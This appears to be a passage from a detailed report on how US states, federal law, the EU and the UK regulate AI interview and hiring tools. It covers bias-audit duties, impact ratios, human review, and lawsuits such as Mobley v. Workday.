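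The department chose the second standard in its interim draft of 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, supported that choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce but objected to the conditions that trigger the presumption. Under the draft, the presumption applies if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained recruiter who watches an interview, forms her own view and agrees with the software would fall under the presumption. This would happen more often with more accurate software.

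A recruiter who watched the interview can rebut the presumption, because the draft accepts independent review of substantial information as grounds for rebuttal. The shop's recruiter opened only the top 40 of 350 interviews, so she can't use those grounds for the other 310. Only the employer knows which interviews its staff watched, so it makes sense for the employer to have to produce the evidence.

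Crenshaw reports that the draft also accepts "consistently applied hard cut-offs" as a ground for rebuttal, and he wants the rules to exempt threshold-based checks altogether. Requiring every driver to have a licence is a cut-off that involves no AI judgement. Rejecting everyone below the 33rd percentile on an AI interview is also a consistent cut-off, but the AI's scores determine who falls below it. If the final rules don't distinguish between the two, the most automated form of rejection could be the easiest to exempt.

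### What employers and vendors must do in Colorado

From 1 January 2027, employers must give notice before using a covered tool. A prominent public notice or link close to where people apply is enough. If the tool materially influenced a rejection, the employer must send the candidate a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it within 30 days. The employer must also give the candidate a simple way to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

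She may then ask for inaccurate personal data to be corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the software misheard "I managed the returns desk" as "I damaged the returns desk", she could plausibly have the transcript corrected, but the low score that followed would stand unless somebody reconsidered the decision.

An applicant can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must offer to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. An employer with hundreds of thousands of applicants will presumably argue that it often isn't. Under the bill's definition, the reviewer must be trained and have authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence that is available (for an interview, normally the recording), understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to it. Rereading the score and confirming it therefore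 does not count as a review. Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only the training and the authority to override.

Vendors must give employers documentation that covers a tool's intended uses, the categories of its training data and its "known limitations", including known risks. A vendor that has measured an impact ratio of 0.6 for Black candidates has a known risk and must disclose it. However, the law does not require vendors to test for risks, so a vendor that has never done so has little to disclose.

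Vendors and employers must also keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they complied with the law, such as version numbers and change logs. An employer could meet that duty without keeping the data an auditor would need to calculate a selection rate.

The October draft would, however, let candidates obtain the tool's final score, rank or recommendation on request, according to Crenshaw. Auditors need this data. Crenshaw wants employers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, because people could use disclosed scores to work out a proprietary model's logic. Rejected candidates could also pool their scores and compare them by race or sex without the vendor's cooperation. A sample of volunteers would be weak evidence, but outsiders usually have no scores at all now.

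Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If the office thinks a violation can be fixed, it must normally give the company 60 days to do so, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. Crenshaw quotes the department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, and asks for at least twelve months before the rules apply. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt the rules.

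The bill's liability provisions may do more to encourage testing than its disclosure duties. A candidate can't sue over a missing notice, but she can still sue for discrimination under existing law, and complying with the notice and record-keeping duties is no defence. Both the vendor and the employer can be liable, and a court divides the fault according to each one's share in the violation. A contract clause that makes one of them cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory conduct is void, so a vendor can't sell an untested tool and leave the whole risk with the employer, and an employer can't rely on the vendor's promise to pay.

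### California: civil rights rules and privacy rules

California approaches interview AI from two directions, and the two sets of rules have very different scopes.

The civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems, including those that only help a person decide. They don't require anti-bias testing, but they make evidence of such testing, or the lack of it, relevant to both a discrimination claim and the employer's defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. Employers must keep related records for four years, including the data these systems use and produce. These records are much more useful to a later auditor than Colorado's version numbers because they can include the scores themselves.

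The privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply from 1 January 2027 and cover fewer employers. Zweifel-Keegan says they cover only businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy act. The act doesn't apply to a company that has less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households a year, and makes no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. The shop with 350 applicants would probably be exempt.

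The technology must also "substantially replace" human decision-making. It does so unless a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. HireVue's chart, for example, sorts candidates into three tiers. A recruiter who watches the middle tier's interviews and weighs them against the scores is involved enough to meet this test. If she rejects the bottom tier without watching their interviews, the tool has substantially replaced her for those candidates. The employer could therefore owe privacy duties to candidates in the bottom tier but not to those in the middle tier.

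Where the rules apply, before collecting the data, the employer must explain how the tool works, what its output is for and what part a human plays. Candidates can later find out what output the tool produced about them and how the employer used it. The employer must also assess the risks of using the tool for hiring decisions, but it can do this itself.

The strongest incentive to test comes from an exception to the opt-out rule. Normally the business must let people opt out of automated decisions or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. It need not offer an opt-out if, when making a hiring decision, it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants to interview everybody by AI must therefore be ready to show that its tool meets both of these last conditions.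 New York City's audit does not test whether the tool works. A tool that scores "culture fit" would have difficulty qualifying, because culture fit is hard to call an ability. The employer initially decides whether it meets the conditions, without needing outside approval.

### Connecticut, Texas, New Jersey and Maryland

Connecticut's SB 5, like California's rules, treats anti-bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case but does not require it. Its notice duties begin in October 2027.

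Texas also gives companies a reason to test. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through testing can use this in its defence against the state's attorney general. The Act forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. An impact ratio of 0.6 therefore creates little risk under the Act, and an employer that hires only in Texas has less reason to calculate one than an employer in California.

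New Jersey's discrimination rules cover neutral practices with unequal effects, known as disparate impact, and apply to automated hiring tools. Barnes & Thornburg's *Disparate Impact, Divergent Paths* groups the state with California and New York, which wrote disparate impact into state law before Illinois did. Maryland's statute is the narrowest. Since 2020, it has required employers to get a signed waiver before using facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview. It does not cover tools that analyse only the transcript.

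### Testing as a defence

A state can give employers a reason to test their tools without requiring audits. Suppose a rejected candidate in California sues an employer and shows that women had an impact ratio of 0.75. If the employer had tested the tool on its own applicants six months earlier, found a gap, and removed the question that caused most of it, its lawyers can use that in its defence. If it relied on a vendor's three-year-old test from another industry, the candidate's lawyers can argue that the test was out of date and too narrow. They can also use the absence of any testing against the employer. The rules don't prescribe a testing method, which suits tools that New York City's formula doesn't fit, such as an LLM that writes summaries.

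Testing can also hurt the company that does it. Suppose a vendor tests two versions of its scoring model. The first agrees with expert raters slightly better, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.67, but its impact ratio is 0.70, compared with 0.85 for the second. If an employer in Illinois uses the first, a candidate who obtains those results has strong evidence that a less discriminatory method was available. If the vendor had never built the second version, she would have had to find the alternative herself. Companies know this, and some will have their lawyers commission the tests, hoping to keep bad results confidential while still disclosing good ones in court.

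The incentive to test also depends on how likely a lawsuit is. A candidate who doesn't know that software scored her interview is unlikely to sue over it, so the notice duties in Illinois and Colorado strengthen that incentive even though they don't mention testing. But she can't learn from a notice how the tool scored other people, and she can't work out a selection rate from her own rejection.

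None of these states requires the tester to be independent. A vendor's internal test counts as evidence, though an outside audit would probably carry more weight with a judge, especially if the auditor chose the data. New York City requires every covered employer to publish its impact ratios before anyone complains. California's approach can require a better test, but that test may be disclosed only after someone has sued.

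## Federal discrimination law and the lawsuits over hiring AI

No federal statute requires a bias audit of interview AI, but three older statutes apply to its use on candidates: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (which protects people aged 40 and over), and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Candidates can sue under all three even if no federal agency supports their claim. This matters more now that the federal government is abandoning disparate-impact cases.

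### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

Suppose the shop's impact ratio for women had been 0.70 instead of 0.80, and a rejected woman sued under Title VII. She would first have to show that a particular practice, here the AI interview score, caused the gap. Figures for the whole hiring process would usually not be enough, since the work sample or the references might have caused it.

If she succeeds, the employer has the burden of proving that the score is job-related and consistent with business necessity, so an employer with no evidence loses this step. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, describes a trucking company that rejected women as drivers because of a test. It had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. The company settled for $500,000 with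 the EEOC, the federal regulator that Burrows then chaired.

Even if the score is job-related, the woman can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would meet its needs equally well and discriminate less. For an interview tool, the alternative could be the same model with one question removed.

An employer that has tested its tool therefore has evidence for each step: selection rates for the first, a validation study for the second, and a record of the alternatives it tried for the third. But Title VII doesn't require an employer to test its tool or collect this evidence. As in the states, the pressure to test comes from the chance of a claim. The EEOC can add to that pressure by demanding records that a rejected candidate never sees.

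### Disability law and accommodation

The Americans with Disabilities Act also bars tests that screen out disabled people without good reason. Unlike disparate-impact law on race and sex, it requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, such as captions for a deaf candidate or extra time for one who stammers. Employers must also give tests in a way that measures the applicant's skills and not the disability.

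Employers owe these duties to each candidate individually. Even if a tool had an impact ratio of 1.00 for deaf candidates as a group, an employer would still break the law by refusing captions to a deaf candidate who needed them. A bias audit can't detect such a refusal. At most, it could show that deaf candidates score badly in general, and only if someone had recorded who was deaf.

### The federal retreat

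None of the federal actions since January 2025 amends a statute. They change what agencies advise, investigate and collect.

| Federal action | Date | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC removes its guidance on AI in hiring | Early 2025 | Advice to employers |
| Executive Order 14281 on disparate impact | 23 April 2025 | Enforcement by federal agencies |
| Justice Department joins a suit against Colorado's AI Act | April 2026 | A state law that Colorado has since replaced |
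| Office of Legal Counsel opinion on Title VII | 9 June 2026 | The EEOC's reading of the statute |
| Federal hiring rules drop the Uniform Guidelines | 31 July 2026 | Hiring by federal agencies |
| EEOC proposal to end workforce demographic reports | Summer 2026 | Federal data, if it becomes final |
| EEOC plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines | January 2027 (planned) | Federal guidance, if it becomes final |

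In May 2023 the EEOC warned employers that they could be liable for disparate impact from hiring AI, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. HR Dive reported that the agency withdrew its AI documents after President Trump reversed his predecessor's AI policy. In April 2025 he ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate-impact theory to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The law firm Jackson Lewis reported that the EEOC would halt its disparate-impact investigations.

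The June 2026 opinion goes further by reinterpreting the three steps. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, an employer would need to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. The candidate would have to prove that the practice directly caused the gap and name an equally effective alternative. Almost any interview score could pass as useful, so an employer would have much less reason to pay for a validation study.

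The opinion's reasoning would also exclude most claims about AI. Under the passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), disparate impact is a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination", with liability only where the effects strongly suggest intent. A scoring model that learned from experts' skewed ratings has no intent, and the employer that bought it may not know about the skew.

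But the opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It leaves private claims and state laws in place, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Burrows rejects the opinion's central argument, that the doctrine pushes employers to favour some groups over others. She replies that Title VII forbids only unjustified disparate impact and protects every group equally. She is defending her own agency's former policy, but she is right that Congress reaffirmed the doctrine in 1991, and the executive branch can't repeal it. A court could still adopt the opinion's constitutional reasoning, and candidates would then lose claims they have now. Fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance in September saying that the doctrine remains enforceable, according to Mills's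 *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has removed the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, from the rules for federal hiring, but it kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related and professionally developed. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited. The EEOC plans to rescind its own version, but the law firm Ogletree Deakins stresses that this is a statement of intent and not yet a change in the law. Title VII doesn't mention the four-fifths rule, so rescission would remove an official benchmark, but people could still bring discrimination claims under the statute.

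The EEOC also proposes to stop collecting the EEO-1 and similar reports on the make-up of workforces. Twenty-two attorneys general objected in August, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition Opposing Trump Administration's Proposal to Eliminate Collection* (2026). They complained that the agency had allowed only 30 days for comments on ending a data collection that began more than 60 years ago. Investigators can use the reports to decide where to look, but they can't calculate an interview tool's impact ratio from them because the reports count employees, not applicants.

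Federal action against state AI laws has so far centred on Colorado. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit over the state's 2024 AI Act, its first intervention in a case about a state AI law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). The challengers argued that a duty to avoid "differential treatment or impact" compels speech and writes the state's ideology into private AI systems. The court paused enforcement without ruling on that argument, because xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general all asked it to suspend the case while the legislature reconsidered the Act. The department could try the same argument against Illinois' ban on discriminatory uses of AI.

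### A deaf applicant's video interview

A complaint gives one side's account. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that account is true and decides only whether it describes a violation. The four cases below have therefore produced several rulings about who can sue whom, but no finding that a tool is biased.

The case closest to interview scoring involves D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), filed in March with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency, accuses the software company Intuit and HireVue of disability and race discrimination. D.K. had worked for Intuit for five tax seasons, most recently as a lead for a team of about 400 tax associates, and had earned a bonus every year. In 2023 she warned Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. In 2024 she applied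 for a promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit sent her a HireVue interview.

She asked for captions typed by a person. Intuit told her that HireVue's software had subtitles she could turn on, but according to the complaint there was no such option when she began. She relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words. Intuit rejected her in August and later told her in feedback to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

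The complaint makes two claims. The first is that Intuit failed to accommodate D.K., which depends on what happened to her and needs no statistics. The second is that HireVue's AI misrecognized her speech and gave her a lower score as a result. For this claim, the complaint cites research showing that speech recognition makes many more errors with deaf speakers, describes what HireVue's platform can do, and infers that a lower score was likely. D.K. thought the feedback was automated because of its return address and generic wording.

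HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". If that is true, the second claim would fail against the scoring software, regardless of the research on accents. The first claim would still stand, although Intuit says it accommodates all candidates. The complaint contains no audit or selection rates, and it alleges on "information and belief" that the successful candidates were neither deaf nor Indigenous, the usual phrase for something a complainant can't yet prove. Neither agency appears to have announced a decision.

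D.K. had one unusually good piece of evidence, though it concerned another tool. In her first year, Intuit's software rated how closely she followed scripts on customer calls, and she scored badly even though customers rated her highly. She and her manager worked out that the software was not recognizing her speech correctly, and Intuit moved her to text chat. Most applicants can't compare a software score with their work in this way, because nobody sees them do the job.

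### Claims that need no proof of bias

In Massachusetts, Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS under the state's lie-detector law, arguing that software that rates honesty from a person's face is a lie detector. He did not allege discrimination. The law bans employers from using lie detectors on applicants and requires them to give applicants written notice of the ban. Baker applied for a supply-chain job in January 2021 and had a HireVue interview. His complaint alleged that Affectiva software tracked his smiles, smirks and other expressions, and that the resulting "employability score" covered his "innate sense of integrity and honor", HR Dive reported.

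In February 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts let *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* proceed. CVS had argued that a missing notice did Baker no harm. The judge found that Baker had plausibly lost the chance to make an informed choice about the interview, according to the law firm Verrill. The two sides settled confidentially that July, and other applicants have since brought similar suits.

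The settlement left open whether the software had scored Baker's facial expressions. HireVue has said that it stopped scoring them in March 2020, ten months before Baker applied. CVS may have been using an older version, or Baker may have been wrong about what the software did. No audit played a part in the case, and no one had to establish whether the score measured honesty or anything else.

Two job applicants sued Eightfold under the Fair Credit Reporting Act in a California state court in January 2026, and the case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, is now in federal court. Eightfold's software predicts how well applicants fit a job and labels them with phrases such as "team player" or "introvert" before a human reads the application, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that these profiles are consumer reports, so Eightfold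 needed to make disclosures and obtain consent. They don't have to prove that the algorithm was biased, as the National Law Review notes. Wilful violations cost $100 to $1,000 each, which would be $35,000 to $350,000 for the shop's 350 applicants.

In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses what applicants provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The question was still open when Mills wrote in October. Even if Eightfold loses, the theory may not apply to many interview tools. A tool that scores only the answers a candidate recorded for one employer fits Eightfold's defence better than one that also collects data from elsewhere.

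### Mobley v. Workday

Since 2017, Derek Mobley has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and all of them rejected him. Some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that a machine had made them. The timing is decent evidence of automation but little evidence of bias, because a simple automated rule about licences or qualifications can also reject people immediately or overnight.

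Mobley's suit, filed in February 2023, alleges that Workday's tools have a disparate impact by race, age and disability. The tools match applications to job requirements and don't interview anyone. The case matters for interview AI because Mobley sued the vendor rather than the employers. The EEOC, under its previous leadership, filed briefs supporting him. Workday calls the claims false and told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of hiring.

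In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. She held that common evidence could answer the central question, whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on them, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government. Under New York City's audit law, by contrast, that weight determines whether the law applies. In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on that point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

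The plaintiffs later added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, and in June 2026 Lin let those proceed as well. Under the ruling, described in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, Workday can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. Applicants outside California can also rely on the state's law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. They would find it harder to use this route against HireVue, which has its headquarters in Utah.

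Lin also let Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, pursue a disability claim. Hughes alleges that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. An interview tool could also infer illness from a candidate's explanation of a career gap. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it. Workday has since answered a fourth amended complaint and denied all liability, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

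### The fight over Workday's bias tests

Of the four cases, only *Mobley* has involved bias tests of the tool, and the plaintiffs haven't been able to see them. They asked for the data, code and results, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in May 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. Lin upheld the decision on 24 June.

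The plaintiffs had argued that Workday gave up the privilege when it advertised its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet" and when it showed an external auditor the 2023 test data for one of its products. The court rejected both arguments. That same month, Workday told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups, a claim the plaintiffs had no way to check. Workday can't easily make the same claim in court. Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, warns that a company puts the privilege at risk if it relies on favourable test results at trial.

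Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because the customers own them. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Without such records, the plaintiffs can't calculate a selection rate, which makes the first step of a disparate-impact claim very hard to prove. Beeler did order Workday to produce its own workforce reports, including the EEO-1, because it uses the same tools on its own applicants. The EEOC wants to abolish those reports, among others.

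Mandatory audits have an advantage over voluntary tests, whoever conducts them, because legal privilege doesn't keep their published results from plaintiffs. Any plaintiff can read the ratios published under New York City's rules, whereas a voluntary test may stay with the company's lawyers even after someone sues. The law firm Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulators. A company that follows this advice has good reason to run the more thorough test for its lawyers and publish only what the law requires. Hiring an external auditor doesn't ensure that plaintiffs can see the data either, since Workday's auditor saw data that the plaintiffs still can't.

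## Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and other countries

The European Union's AI Act requires far more of vendors than New York City does, but it lets vendors of hiring tools assess their own compliance. Most of these requirements don't apply until December 2027. Until then, the main EU rules for AI interviews are a ban on inferring candidates' emotions and an older data protection law that limits automated decisions. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its data protection regulator has audited vendors itself.

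### Which interview tools are high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by purpose. Point 4 covers AI intended for recruitment or selection, such as software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of official examples, lists a tool that scores applicants' written or oral answers and ranks the applicants to determine who gets an interview.

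Classification under the Act depends on the purpose for which the vendor sells the tool, so it doesn't change from one employer to the next as it can in New York City. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says the key issue under the draft guidelines is whether the output materially influences decisions, even if a recruiter formally makes them. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that involving a human in the decision does not by itself change the classification. An employer that avoids New York City's audit by giving the score less weight would still be using a high-risk system in the EU. The rules can also apply to American and British companies that assess candidates based in the EU (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

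Article 6 exempts some tools, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. The exemption covers software that schedules interviews or sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database. It never covers tools that profile people, which means automatically evaluating aspects of a person such as performance at work.

The Commission's hiring examples do not include a tool that only summarises interviews. A faithful summary could count as preparation for the recruiter's own assessment, but one that evaluates the candidate looks like profiling, which would probably make the tool high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *AI recruitment* explains that vendors make the initial assessment of whether they are exempt and document their reasons.

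### What the vendor must do, and who checks

Article 10 of the Act requires the vendor to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The vendor must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. If a scoring model learned from experts' ratings, the vendor should examine those ratings too.

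The EU AI Act sets no impact ratio or pass mark, but the vendor must describe in its technical documentation how it measured "potentially discriminatory impacts" and include signed, dated test reports. A vendor would almost certainly have to compare groups in some way to comply, but it can choose the groups, the measure and the acceptable gap.

The vendor must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions and, "when appropriate", tell employers how well the tool performs for particular groups. Results for each group could reveal problems that an average hides, such as speech recognition that mistranscribes certain accents. The vendor must design the tool so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it.

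Before selling the tool, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment. For hiring tools, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which means the vendor checks its own quality management and documentation, then signs a declaration that the tool complies, with no outside body involved. The Act reserves outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed it under other laws. A vendor that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards gets a presumption of conformity, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains.

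National authorities provide external oversight. They can demand a vendor's documentation and data, and can fine the vendor up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. They do not have to examine a tool before it goes on sale, and may never examine it.

### What the employer must do

Employers must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If they control the tool's logs, they must keep them for at least six months. They must also tell candidates that the tool makes or helps make decisions about them, and a rejected candidate can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. Private employers generally don't have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights, a duty that falls mainly on public bodies and on companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price certain insurance.

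An employer can also take on the vendor's duties by accident. If it pastes interview transcripts into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for scores, it has arguably changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, which would make the employer the provider under Article 25. It would then need its own technical documentation and conformity assessment, which few small employers are likely to know.

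EU member states can add duties. Spain now gives firms 30 working days to answer existing workers' requests for information about workplace algorithms, according to *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026).

### The new timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and older guides such as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* still give that date. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for hiring tools to 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. One reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

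Some tools will have longer to comply. Under Article 111, the duties apply to a system already on the market only once its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies this grace period. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to describe later changes as minor. Replacing the LLM inside an interview tool could alter every score, but it will be hard to say whether that is a significant change in design.

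### The ban on inferring emotions

The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 (CMS, 2026), and the omnibus did not postpone them. Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the workplace ban also covers candidates during selection and hiring. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

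The guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. An interview tool may not infer from a candidate's trembling voice that she is nervous. It may detect that she is whispering, as long as it doesn't infer an emotion from this. Text isn't biometric data, so the tool may infer from her transcript that she "lacks enthusiasm", but it may not infer this from her voice.

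The ban also doesn't cover scoring pronunciation or fluency, because that doesn't involve inferring an emotion. Its application to personality is less clear. A tool that predicts conscientiousness from tone of voice seems to fall outside the ban if it doesn't infer emotions in the process, but it would still be high-risk.

### Automated decisions and sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to every interview tool that handles candidates' data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, a candidate can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

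Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply to a vendor when the employer makes the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If an employer rejects everyone in the bottom tier of interview scores, the same reasoning should apply to the vendor that produced the scores.

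Enforcement in hiring may soon increase. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its coordinated enforcement in 2027. Participating regulators will look at candidate-screening tools and at candidates' right of access to their data. Fines can be large. In a case outside hiring, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions and insufficient information about profiling, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. But Article 22 protects people individually, so an employer could give every rejected candidate a human review on request without ever comparing men's and women's results.

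The GDPR also makes that comparison harder for some groups. It treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which companies may process only under specific conditions. Sex and age aren't on the list, so a vendor can test for a gap between men and women more easily than for one between ethnic groups.

The AI Act lets vendors of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. The omnibus widened this legal basis, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One condition in the Act's original text was that no other party could access the data. This condition protects candidates, but it could also prevent an independent auditor from getting the data needed to check the vendor's figures.

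### The UK regulator's audits of vendors

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, carried out voluntary audits of companies that make or supply recruitment AI. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) lists 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part.

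Some of the tools scored interview transcripts, and others used language, tone and content in video interviews to predict personality. The ICO's audits left out generative AI and biometric tools such as emotion detection, so they provide no evidence about interview scoring by LLMs. The auditors reviewed policies and design documents and interviewed staff. The main steps the ICO lists don't include running the tools or recalculating any selection rates.

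Many vendors were already testing for adverse impact, often with the four-fifths rule as a minimum, and could generally show what they had done about the bias they found. But the data were often poor. Several vendors guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity, usually from their names and often without telling the candidates. The ICO concluded that such guesses were not accurate enough to monitor bias.

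Software that infers which group candidates belong to can hide a disparity. Say a tool advances 50% of one group and 35% of another group of the same size, an impact ratio of 0.70. If the vendor's software misclassifies 20% of each group as the other, the first group will appear to have a rate of 47% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 35%) and the second a rate of 38%. The ratio rises to 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. Asking candidates directly in an optional survey, as the ICO suggests, avoids these errors, but some people won't answer.

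One vendor had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on its being "at least better than random". Another, which ran a search tool for finding candidates, had not tested for bias itself but had used, and may have paid for, a test by an outside organisation. That test used only artificial data, so the outsider's involvement did little to make it a good one. The ICO told the vendor to test with accurate and adequate information. The vendor was also letting recruiters filter people by their inferred gender and ethnicity.

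The ICO suggests that vendors "consider" external audits but does not require them. Its report doesn't name the vendors in its case studies or publish their impact ratios, so employers can't use it to choose between products.

### The UK's looser rule on automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given employers more freedom to make solely automated decisions since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards. The tighter restrictions still apply to decisions based on special-category data. An employer can therefore let software reject candidates after an interview if it tells them about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

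The safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and many employers seem to misjudge this. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO found that the tools often made them. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager sees candidates marked red, amber or green, concentrates on the greens, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated. By the same standard, the rejections of the 310 shop applicants whose interviews the recruiter never opened are also solely automated.

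According to *Key findings*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), many employers had not fully assessed whether their results were biased, and only a few reviewed them regularly. But in the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, many employers reported asking vendors about bias tests, running trials or monitoring results. The two findings are consistent if the checks were superficial. The employers had volunteered to talk to the ICO, so others may well do less. The ICO expects employers to keep asking vendors for their tests and to run their own trials, but it does not expect them to hire an outside auditor.

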